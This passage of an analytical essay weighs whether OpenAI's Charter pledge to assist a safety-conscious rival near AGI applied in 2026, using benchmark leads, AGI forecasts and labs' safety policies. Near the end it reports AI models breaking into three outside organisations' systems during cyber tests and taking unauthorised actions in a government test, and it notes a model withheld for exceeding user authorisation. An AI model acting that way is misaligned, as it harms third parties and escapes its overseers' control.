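Dividing the gap in scores by the rate of progress gives a more stable estimate of a lead, because a small revision to a score changes it only slightly. At 14 points a year, one point equals 26 days, and at 15 points a year, 24 days. When GPT-6 Astra came out, Epoch scored it at 167, against 165 for the next-best model, which gives OpenAI a lead of about seven weeks.

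The seven-week estimate is very uncertain. Epoch's 90% intervals for the best models of 2026 extend about three points either side of the estimate, and three points is eleven weeks of progress. Epoch tests both models on many of the same benchmarks, so they probably share some of the error, which makes their order a bit more certain than the intervals suggest. Still, nobody could distinguish a seven-week lead from a tie with much confidence.

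The conversion also assumes that the follower advances at the frontier's average pace. Anthropic's Claude 2 was 6.7 points behind GPT-4 in July 2023. That gap equaled ten months of progress at that period's pace, but Anthropic closed it in less than eight.

Estimating the lag from the gap in scores was much less accurate for 23 April 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro. That model scored 161.7, while Anthropic's best release, Claude Opus 4.7, had 155.9. The 5.8-point gap suggests that Anthropic was five months behind, but Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro 47 days later.

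Part of the explanation is the choice of model. OpenAI's "Pro" versions use much more computing power on each question than its ordinary ones, and the ordinary GPT-5.5 was only 2.7 points, or about ten weeks, ahead of Claude Opus 4.7. The other part is that Anthropic had a better model than Opus 4.7 but had not put it on general release.

### Leads in task length

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their time horizons. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Horizons have grown exponentially, so a lead of a given number of months corresponds to a fixed ratio between two developers' horizons. According to Globaia, a site that charts AI trends, horizons double every four months. At that rate, the model of a developer that is L months ahead has a horizon 2^(L/4) times as long as that of its competitor's model.

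A three-month lead is then a factor of about 1.7 in task length. If the leader's best model could do five-hour tasks half the time, the follower's could do three-hour tasks equally often. A seven-week lead is a factor of about 1.3, and a one-year lead is a factor of 8.

The lead in months depends on the doubling time, which has changed. Epoch AI points to a 40% acceleration in METR's horizons from October 2024. If horizons doubled every six months instead of every four, a ratio of 1.7 would mean a lead of about four and a half months. Small ratios are also hard to measure, because long tasks are expensive to build and require paying skilled people to spend hours or days on each one. When a model can do most of the longest tasks in the set, its measured horizon is only a lower bound, so comparing two such models reveals little.

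Time horizons are therefore better for ruling out a large lead than for measuring a small one, since an eightfold difference would be hard to miss.

### When the tests disagree

Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, publishes another widely used index, which sometimes has a different company in the lead. In late July 2026, Anthropic's new Claude Opus 5 led that index with a score of 61, followed by Fable 5 with 60 and GPT-5.6 Sol with 59. Epoch ranked GPT-5.6 Sol above the other two at the time.

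The measured gap between developers can depend heavily on the choice of tests. TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı* recounts how Artificial Analysis went through three versions of its index in about a week in September. On the version in use when GPT-6 Astra came out, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 led it by 66 to 61. Four days later, Artificial Analysis dropped a science test that had saturated and added new ones, and the score became 57 to 55. Three days after that, it added two more tests, covering work in a computer terminal and the automation of office workflows, and the two models, themselves unchanged, were level at 53.

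Artificial Analysis had good reasons for the changes. It replaced the saturated test and raised the share of private test questions, which developers can't train on, from 20% to 45%. But someone checking in early September whether OpenAI was behind could have found any of three answers in this index, and a fourth in Epoch's, where Astra was ahead.

Artificial Analysis (2026) found that OpenAI's Astra matched Fable 5.1 at about 40% of the cost per task, so OpenAI was ahead in what it could do with a fixed budget.

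The lead changed again in November, when Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and passed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which had been at the top, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took second place that month, and Artificial Analysis (2026) rated Google's Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, slightly above Carbon. All three companies had a serious claim to be near the front within a few weeks of one another.

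Which developer led depended on the task. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* gives results for the models available when Fable 5.2 came out. On a test of long programming tasks, Fable 5.2 scored 69.9%, GPT-6 Astra 65.5% and Gemini 4 Carbon 61.2%. On business workflows, Carbon led with 53.9%, followed by Fable 5.2 with 51.4% and Astra with 41.4%. On a simulated two-armed robot, Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, more than double the score of either Astra or Anthropic's previous model. Companies can have similar average scores across tests like these even when each is months ahead on some kind of task.

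The top score on Epoch's index also kept rising. Globaia, which uses Epoch's data, puts it at 174 and counts 12 changes of lead between labs since GPT-4. The September table and Astra's release together account for ten of them. The other two may be Google and then Anthropic taking first place in the autumn, as they did on the other index, though Globaia's text doesn't name them. A rise from 167 to 174 would be half a year of progress in about three months, but revisions may explain part of it, since Globaia also puts GPT-4 at 122, four points below Epoch's September figure.

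### Models the public has not seen

Public scores show the true lead only if both companies wait equally long to release their finished models. If Anthropic takes two months to release a finished model and OpenAI takes four, Anthropic will look two months further ahead than it is. These delays vary a lot between models, and companies rarely disclose them.

The delay between announcing a model and releasing it can be longer than a rival's entire time in the lead. Epoch dates o3's announcement to 20 December 2024 and its release to 16 April 2025, nearly four months later. Gemini 2.5 Pro's sixteen days in the lead came between those dates. OpenAI may have improved o3 before releasing it, but it already had a model of that kind, and the released version scored 2.4 points higher than Google's. Google was quite likely never ahead that spring.

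The same may be true of Gemini 3 Pro's lead in November 2025. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 Pro 23 days later, and it scored two points higher. No company can build a frontier model from scratch in 23 days, so OpenAI must have done most of the work before Google took the lead.

Anthropic's best-known example is Claude Mythos Preview, which it announced in April 2026 and gave only to selected organisations because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. Later disclosures support that explanation. In Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), Luke Emberson found that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June, more than three and a half times the highest monthly figure before Mythos.

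Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, lists Anthropic's Mythos at 159.2 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. This score can't be compared directly with Epoch's scores to measure how far ahead Mythos put Anthropic. According to the reference page *Epoch AI*, Anthropic added many private benchmarks to Epoch's method, and its data overlaps little with the public data.

If they were, Mythos would have been 3.3 points above Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic would have had about twelve weeks of progress that its public releases didn't show. But Mythos would have been less than a point ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, the best public model at the start of April, and 2.5 points behind GPT-5.5 Pro, which came out later that month. This would also better explain how Anthropic caught up in just under seven weeks, since a company 2.5 points behind needs about nine.

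OpenAI has held models back as well. In September 2026 it decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within what users had authorised, its head of safety systems told CBS News (*OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). No public index includes GPT-6.1 Astra, so the indexes ranked OpenAI on the older GPT-6 Astra through October. That month it also stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for a time, which OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes as a "real competitive cost". Its public scores therefore understated the capability of its best models in September, though the pause may have reduced any lead those scores didn't show.

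The index offers some evidence that no developer was hiding a lead of a year or more. A company that was secretly a year ahead would raise the record by about 14 points when it released its best model. The biggest jump since GPT-4 was 6.6 points, when OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. That is less than six months of progress at the later pace, and it came more from a new technique, training models to reason at length before they answer, than from finished models that had been held back.

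This argument applies only to models that companies eventually release. A developer could keep its best system inside the company and use it to build the next one, and its lead could grow without showing up in any public ranking. Pachocki wrote that AI had already made "meaningful design contributions" to OpenAI's most recent models.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 Pachocki published OpenAI's internal perplexity figures, which gave outsiders a partial view of the company's unreleased work. He proposed perplexity as a basis for shared limits on AI development. Large language models learn by predicting the next token, a short chunk of text, and perplexity measures how well they do it. Log-perplexity is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, so lower is better.

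Pachocki gave losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4, measured on OpenAI's own code, and said its models had since gone below 0.8. If these figures use natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-3.5 gave the right token a typical probability of 37% and GPT-4 gave it 40%. A later model, at about 0.76 (47%), began producing what he called groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expected further new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70.

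The post's chart extended past OpenAI's released models. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, pointed out a large drop from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap to the next internal model. So OpenAI had a better model than the one it was selling, at least at prediction. That is normal for a company that is always training its next model, and it doesn't give OpenAI a lead unless its rivals have nothing similar.

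The only direct comparison with another company came from Microsoft. Its AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, reported that its MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test data, in the same range as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 Sol in July, so Microsoft seems to have been at least four months behind on base models, and further behind if OpenAI had finished its base model well before the release. Microsoft is OpenAI's long-standing partner, and Suleyman called its access to the test data a special case.

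Comparing other companies this way is harder. Developers cut text into tokens differently, and longer tokens are usually harder to guess, so a company that uses them will tend to get a worse score for an equally good model. Suleyman suggested reporting the number of bits needed per byte of text, which corrects for token length. Companies would also have to agree on which text to use, because a model that had seen more code like OpenAI's in training would do better on OpenAI's data even if it was no better in general. Google DeepMind researchers raised the more basic objection that a low score doesn't prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

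Even with a common test, perplexity would leave out much of what separates developers. Pachocki acknowledged that it doesn't measure the gains from step-by-step reasoning. By thezvi's reading of the chart, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same perplexity, though OpenAI released them nearly three years apart and Epoch scores them 27 points apart. Two companies could therefore have equally good base models even if one's finished models were years behind the other's.

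The measurements may also be unreliable. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi was concerned that the chart may not correct for this. The researcher Toby Ord wondered whether the shape of the curve was an artefact, which thezvi thought was unlikely but possible because OpenAI had little text its models hadn't already seen.

Anthropic, which had the best claim to be ahead of OpenAI for much of 2026, had not published its own figures. It had just sold shares to the public, and thezvi thought securities law would probably keep it from publishing the figures before 14 December.

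## Whether any rival had a better-than-even chance of AGI within two years

Even with Anthropic's perplexity figures, outsiders would know only how good its models are now. To apply the trigger, OpenAI would have to estimate the chance that Anthropic, or Google, builds AGI in the next two years. There are many published forecasts of AGI, but the estimate can depend on how AGI is defined and whether the forecast is about one company or any company. Few forecasts use the Charter's definition, and almost none are about a single company.

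### From any developer to one rival

Most forecasters estimate when the first AGI will exist, regardless of who builds it. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, invented a leading company called OpenBrain for its scenario *AI 2027* to avoid singling out a real one. It imagined the other developers three to nine months behind. The scenario's dates therefore don't show whether Anthropic, Google or OpenAI would build AGI first.

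Suppose three developers are equally good, and there is a 50% chance that at least one of them builds AGI within two years. If they succeed or fail together, each has a 50% chance. If their chances are independent, each has a chance p that satisfies

1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.5

which gives about 21%. If "success" means building AGI first, the three split the 50% and get about 17% each.

The same assumptions determine how likely AGI from anyone would have to be before each of the three passed 50%:

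| Assumption | Each developer's chance, if the chance for anyone is 50% | Chance for anyone at which each developer passes 50% |
|---|---|---|
| They succeed or fail together | 50% | over 50% |
| Their chances are independent | 21% | over 87.5% |
| Only the first to succeed counts | 17% | impossible, since each gets 33% at most |

OpenAI can hardly have meant the last of these. A race between three evenly matched developers is very dangerous, yet under that reading none of them would ever qualify for help, even if AGI were certain to arrive next year. It makes more sense to read "success" as building AGI at all, and to decide separately whether the rival is ahead.

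Developers probably succeed or fail together to a large extent, so the chance that a rival near the front builds AGI within two years should be only slightly lower than the chance that anyone does. It can't be higher, so if the chance that anyone does is 40%, no rival meets the trigger, whichever company is in the lead.

### Whose forecast, and of what

OpenAI did not say who would judge a rival's chances, and every candidate has a drawback. The people who run AI companies see unreleased models, but they also raise money on the promise of AGI. Academics and professional forecasters have less to gain, but they know less about what the companies have built.

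Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared several groups' forecasts with eighteen months of progress. Superforecasters, who have the best record on geopolitical questions, underestimated progress most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. Todd found that a good rule would have been to expect whatever they promised in six months to take six to eighteen months.

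That is a better record than their interest in selling AI would suggest. But a two-year forecast stretched in the same proportion becomes two to six years, and only the two-year end of that range is compatible with the trigger. Todd could also score only forecasts of progress so far, since nobody can yet score a forecast of AGI.

OpenAI didn't say whether "most economically valuable work" includes physical work. If it does, software that could do every desk job and nothing else would count as AGI only if desk jobs make up more than half of economically valuable work. AGI as the Charter defines it should arrive no later than a forecaster's date if the forecaster's definition is stricter than the Charter's, and no earlier than that date if the definition is looser.

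### Forecasts from 2018 to 2023

When OpenAI wrote the Charter, most experts thought AGI was decades away. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016 for *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. The combined answers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task within 45 years, and a 50% chance that they would automate every job within about 120 years. The two questions describe nearly the same machines. In the self-published essay *The Most Likely Timeline to AGI*, Wesney (2026) likewise puts the effect of such a change in wording at more than seventy years, so an expert median is of little use without the exact question.

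The founders expected AGI sooner. If Sutskever's most optimistic 2017 guess had been right, somebody would in 2021 have been within two years of AGI.

In 2023 OpenAI's leaders were still vague about dates in public, and neither their statements nor a large survey of researchers came near to giving AGI a better-than-even chance within two years. *Planning for AGI and beyond*, which Altman published that February, mentioned the assist clause again but said AGI could come soon or far in the future. In May he, Brockman and Sutskever wrote in *Governance of superintelligence* that it was "conceivable" that AI would exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers late that year, and the combined forecast was a 10% chance by 2027, and a 50% chance by 2047, that machines would outperform people at every task.

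### What the developers expected in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic made the earliest forecast that could satisfy the trigger. In a March 2025 submission to the White House on AI policy, it said it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027, meaning systems that match the intellectual ability of Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can work alone on tasks that take days or weeks. For desk work, that is at least as strict as the Charter's definition. Anthropic didn't say which company would build these systems, and it was raising money and asking the government to act, both of which are easier if AGI is close. Still, if it meant that this was more likely than not, and expected to be among the builders, it was claiming to be within two years of AGI.

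Altman's forecasts are harder to use. According to the newsletter enlightenedspectator, he called AGI "not a super-useful term" in summer 2025, though by 2026 he was also putting it about two years away. OpenAI's most definite date is its target of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which it restated in *Research acceleration* in September 2026. This is a goal rather than a forecast, and it covers only one occupation. Still, if OpenAI expects to meet it, it would be odd for the company to insist that an equally advanced rival was ten years from AGI.

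Jack Clark sent the Charter to Congress as OpenAI's communications director and later co-founded Anthropic. In May 2026 he put the chance of an AI system that builds its own successor without human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. If the first figure refers to the end of 2027 and the chance rises steadily in between, it would reach 50% around August 2028, a few months after the Charter's two-year window would end. Such a system would need to master only AI development, so AGI in the Charter's sense could take longer.

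*'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years. He defined AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. Hassabis runs one of the two rivals that could plausibly qualify, so he has inside knowledge but also an interest in seeming close.

Amodei's public warnings in September 2026 were more alarming but less exact. According to the headline of Ma (2026), *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei and AI whistleblower Jacob Coxon agree*, both men thought something terrifying could happen in a matter of months. That could happen without AGI, for example through a cyberattack.

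### Outside forecasters before November 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which does not sell AI, surveyed experts in April and May 2026 and published the results in June as *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100, and 2050 as the median year if it did. Together, those figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050. The institute's definition requires AGI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, whereas the Charter requires only "most" work. The stricter definition could explain a few years' difference, but is unlikely to explain the two decades between 2028 and 2050.

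In July 2026, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from the public, was that "weakly general AI" would arrive in August 2028, just over two years away. A system qualifies by passing a fixed set of tests, including a college entrance exam and an old video game, which is much easier than outperforming people at most paid work. The median for the "first general AI system", which must also assemble a model car, was October 2032.

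That summer, even the AI Futures Project, which has long expected AGI early, did not give it a better-than-even chance of arriving within two years. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines only slightly. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would exist by the end of 2028, more than two years after August 2026. The group defines this as AI so good that a company would sooner fire all its human researchers than do without it.

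### METR's report on Anthropic

Three months later the group changed its mind, mostly because of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. Anthropic had let METR's researchers see internal data and interview staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI had caused most of the speed-up.

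This is the best published evidence of how fast a particular rival is moving. Scores for released models couldn't have settled the question because, as thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, they also fit a single jump with Mythos and no lasting acceleration. He thinks the unreleased models rule that out.

Readers can check very little of it, however. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers go faster. METR acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprinted a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions. One was that AI can't yet make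 the most important contributions to model training on its own, so Anthropic's forecast of "powerful AI" by early 2027 was starting to look too early.

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares at the time. In its filing for investors it wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration, which is progress at twice the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thought Anthropic had already crossed it. (Cotra works at METR but did not work on the report.)

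How soon a developer reaches AGI depends on how much work remains as well as how fast it is progressing. A developer that doubles its pace and stays there will reach AGI within two years only if it would have taken less than four at the old pace. Nobody knows how long it would have taken. The shortest forecasts are based on the assumption that progress will keep accelerating as better models speed up the work on the next ones.

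Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's November forecast, took METR's estimate to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had given that less than a 4% chance of happening by November. They then estimated the arrival of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

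- Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the judgement about which experiments are worth running, gave July or September 2027.
- Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI had automated gave late 2027.
- Extending staff members' own reports of how much AI helped them gave mid-2028.
- Keeping only the runs of their full model that matched METR's estimate gave a median of February 2027, although runs that also matched a slower start in May came out later.

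All the forecasters in the group now thought that such a researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. For desk work, that standard is stricter than the Charter's, so AGI as the Charter defines it should be at least as likely. The forecasters published quickly, warned of possible errors, and assumed that nobody would deliberately slow down by much. The group sells no AI, but it wants developers to pause, and short timelines strengthen its case.

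Others moved in the same direction. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi put the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%, but said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028. He also reported that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano was now predicting very rapid progress and calling for a pause.

Naam made the strongest dissent in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that these forecasts rest on tidy benchmark tasks. Using data from inside OpenAI and Google, he found that AI could reliably complete only much shorter tasks in real work. Between June and October 2026, the length of task that AI could complete at OpenAI with an 80% success rate grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extension of METR's trend would predict. METR also discusses the difficulty of measurement in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are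 improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that those capabilities are "getting harder to measure".

Naam's evidence weakens the case that Google was close to AGI. It has less bearing on Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable data. So he and METR could both be right if Anthropic uses AI better than the others, or if its research can speed up even while AI still struggles with messier work.

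### Two-year odds

The table below converts each forecast into the chance that someone meets the forecaster's definition within two years of the forecast. Clark's row is based on his own figures. The other rows assume that success is equally likely in any month until it happens. This assumption is crude, particularly for forecasters who expect progress to accelerate.

| Forecaster | Date | What has to exist | Compared with the Charter | Chance within two years |
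|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clark | May 2026 | AI that builds its successor alone | Narrower | about 40% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's experts | June 2026 | AI better than top professionals at all desk work | Stricter on desk work | about 4% |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | July 2026 | One system that passes a few tests | Much looser | about 49% |
| Metaculus, general AI | July 2026 | A system that passes harder tests, including robotics | Hard to compare | about 20% |
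| Hassabis, via Kanchwala | 2026 | Human-level cognition across the board | Similar | about 43% |
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI that automates all white-collar work | Stricter on desk work | 53% to 84% |

Only the last row exceeds 50%. An average of the forecasts would reach that level only if it gave Lifland and colleagues about two and a half times as much weight as the Forecasting Research Institute's experts. There is some case for this weighting, since the experts answered before METR's report came out and Todd found that such groups had underestimated the pace of progress. But it puts a lot of confidence in a forecast that relies heavily on one redacted report.

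These are still the chances that *anyone* succeeds. The November figure fits Anthropic best, because so much of the forecast depends on Anthropic's own acceleration, but Anthropic's chance must be somewhat lower.

Probably no rival met the timing condition before the autumn of 2026. In November it became hard to tell whether Anthropic met it, and the case for Google was weaker. If Anthropic slowed down so that safety work could catch up, as Amodei urged the industry to do, it would look more like the safety-conscious project described in the Charter but would also be further from AGI.

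### The essay that told OpenAI to surrender

In a 2026 essay summarised by daily.dev, a blogger argued that OpenAI was already bound to step aside. The blogger based this on Altman's forecast of AGI in roughly two years and on leaderboards that ranked OpenAI behind Anthropic and Google.

It is somewhat fair to hold OpenAI to Altman's forecast. He runs the company, and it can't easily tell the public that AGI is two years away, then claim it is ten years away when the promise falls due. But "roughly two years" is too vague for a threshold of exactly 50%. If success is equally likely in any month, a median of 21 months gives a 55% chance within two years, and a median of 27 months gives 46%. By Todd's scorecard, a company leader's forecast is also more likely to be too early than too late.

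The ranking depends on the leaderboard and the date. OpenAI led Epoch's index from December 2025 until June 2026. Altman may also have meant the first AGI from any developer, which would make the rival's chance somewhat lower than his forecast implies.

The argument also leaves out the conditions on values and safety. A second summary, skandium's *OpenAI's Charter Commitment to Surrender AGI Race to Safety-Focused Competitors*, argues that Anthropic meets them. This appears to be the summary's own addition, since the daily.dev summary contains nothing like it and treats Anthropic and Google alike.

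The blogger may not have meant the demand literally. According to daily.dev, the post used the contradiction to show the gap between OpenAI's founding principles and its economic incentives. The argument doesn't have to be flawless to do that. The post's conclusion about timing was premature, though the November forecasts later supported it better than Altman's predictions had.

### Whether GPT-6 Astra is already AGI

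All this assumes that nobody has built AGI yet. If OpenAI already has, no rival can come close to building it "before we do", and the assist clause no longer applies.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, Brockman told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, he answered that the term no longer triggered anything in the company's contract with Microsoft and was more of a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concluded that AGI had become a marketing term.

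*"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) reports that executives suggested Astra could mark the moment AI matched human abilities. But OpenAI made no formal claim to AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*, and Brockman did not tie the claim to a particular model. Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026) quotes him as saying that the AGI era was beginning "whether you view it as this model, the last one, or the next one". Huang, whose company sells chips to AI developers, went further and said AGI had arrived. The AI researcher Gary Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition. Astra met one or two of the ten points in Marcus's own definition.

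The most striking evidence for the claim was a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar game-like puzzles whose rules an AI has to work out for itself. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard software, which lets a model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. With software that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves, Astra scored 99.9% and cost less to run. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

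The higher score is fair, since people also remember what they were thinking a moment ago. But ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI even with that score. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* explains that the puzzles are closed and predictable, unlike the real world. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* adds that OpenAI revised five of its other published figures after the launch.

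Astra's results on office work are more relevant to the Charter's standard, and they are less impressive. It scored 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating multi-step workflows. These scores don't show how people would do on the same tasks, so they can't establish whether Astra outperforms humans. Still, a system that fails more than half of the workflows it is tested on probably doesn't outperform people at most paid work when unsupervised.

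OpenAI would gain little by defining AGI loosely enough to include Astra. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 was already on sale when Astra came out, and it scored higher than Astra on one of the main indexes that day. If Astra was AGI, Fable 5.1 probably was too, and Anthropic would have reached AGI first.

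## Whether any rival counts as value-aligned and safety-conscious

Even if Anthropic was closer to AGI than anyone else in November 2026, OpenAI's pledge would apply to it only if it was also value-aligned and safety-conscious. OpenAI defined neither term, so anyone applying them must first decide what they mean. No OpenAI leader seems to have said in public whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind would qualify.

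### Two readings of "value-aligned"

A project could count as value-aligned by sharing OpenAI's mission that AGI should benefit everyone. Outsiders can check this to some extent from a developer's stated purpose, who owns it and who it lets use its models. But mission statements are easy to write and nearly every AI developer has a benevolent one, so conduct has to count for more.

A project could also count as value-aligned because OpenAI's leaders trust the people who run it. The Charter doesn't say this, but trust would matter a lot in practice, since OpenAI would be relying on a competitor's promises when it helped. This reading also fits what the founders wrote in 2017, when they feared that Demis Hassabis could become a dictator, whatever DeepMind's stated aims.

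The two readings can give opposite answers for the same company. Firstpost notes that former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic. One of them, Amodei, had been OpenAI's vice president of research, according to The Singju Post (2025). He had also pushed for the assist clause, so he presumably agreed with its aims. But he and his co-founders left and became OpenAI's competitors, which gave OpenAI reason to distrust them. Trust also depends on who runs OpenAI. The board that dismissed Altman in November 2023 was willing to discuss a merger with Anthropic, so at least some directors must have thought well of it.

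Altman has said more about the danger of a single winner than about which winner he could accept. Euronews (2026) quoted an April blog post in which he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" to it and that the answer was "for no one to have the ring". The Free Press Journal reported that in September he warned that the results could be "extremely dystopian" if one person or company used a very powerful AI to "impress their worldview onto everyone else". He didn't want any single lab or country to gain outsized power. He named no company in the quoted remarks, though they came days after an essay by Amodei.

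Taken literally, Altman's warning would disqualify every rival, because the assist clause means helping one project build AGI first. It would also rule out OpenAI building AGI first. A milder version of the warning is compatible with the clause, because Altman's remedy is to share the technology broadly, and OpenAI could ask a rival to promise that in return for help.

The shared-mission reading suits a public promise better, because the other reading would let OpenAI get out of it just by disliking the rival. Values may also have mattered less than safety. When OpenAI summarised the clause in February 2023, it wrote of "assisting other organizations to advance safety" but didn't mention their values.

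### What a safety-conscious developer would do

OpenAI wanted the leader to have time for adequate precautions, and some observable tests follow from that. A developer can only use the time well if it notices when its precautions fall short, so it should publish in advance which capabilities would make it add safeguards or stop. Outsiders should be able to check its claims. When something goes wrong, it should disclose the problem and fix the cause. It should also have given something up for safety at least once, because OpenAI would be relying on it to do so again when the stakes were much higher.

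The last test, delaying a model, is the hardest to fake, because even a delay made for show loses the company some sales or puts it somewhat behind its competitors. Any company can publish a policy, and it can invite evaluators in while controlling what they see.

These tests also need a pass mark. If a rival must have an adequate plan for controlling AGI, nobody passes. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine developers on how well they had prepared for catastrophic loss of control and similar dangers, and none did better than a C-. A more workable standard would require the rival to be at least as careful as OpenAI, since stepping aside for a less careful developer would defeat the pledge's purpose.

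### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels by how dangerous they could be, with stricter safeguards at each higher level. Its central commitment, as quoted in PC Gamer, was to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic couldn't keep up with the safeguards. OpenAI would want a very similar commitment from a rival it had stopped competing with.

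Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped this commitment. It has a roadmap of safety goals, regular risk reports with some outside review, and recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said unilateral commitments made no sense while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to Attack of the Fanboy.

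GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* sets out two of the company's arguments. One is that if Anthropic slowed down alone, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The other is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would require expensive safeguards or even a pause.

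The second argument is good because companies will be less candid if a rule punishes them for it. The first is more troubling, since every developer in a race can make it, and OpenAI wrote the assist clause because it feared that developers would reason this way.

Anthropic replaced its old promise with one that depends on having a significant lead. Attack of the Fanboy reports that Anthropic will delay development if it thinks it is leading the race and the risk of a catastrophe is significant. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from July, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

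If a significant lead means several months, Anthropic probably never had one before September 2026, by Epoch's scores. On the days when it took first place from OpenAI, its margin was worth a month of progress at most. By that definition, the new promise had not yet required Anthropic to delay anything.

This condition complements the assist clause, because Anthropic promises to slow down if it has a lead, and OpenAI would give it one by keeping its promise to stop competing. If Anthropic were three months ahead of OpenAI and a year ahead of everyone else, OpenAI's withdrawal could oblige Anthropic to slow down. Google was so close in November 2026 that the withdrawal would have made much less difference then.

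Anthropic's rewrite of its pause pledge counts against it, but less than it would if the clause called for OpenAI to keep racing. It counts even less in a comparison with OpenAI, since the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. The institute's reviewers called this a "moving goalpost" and told Anthropic to reverse its change.

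### The breaches and what Anthropic did about them

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. It found the breaches by reviewing 141,000 test runs, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. It had begun the review after OpenAI disclosed a breach of its own. A few days later the UK's AI Security Institute reported that an Anthropic model had also taken unauthorised actions in one of its tests.

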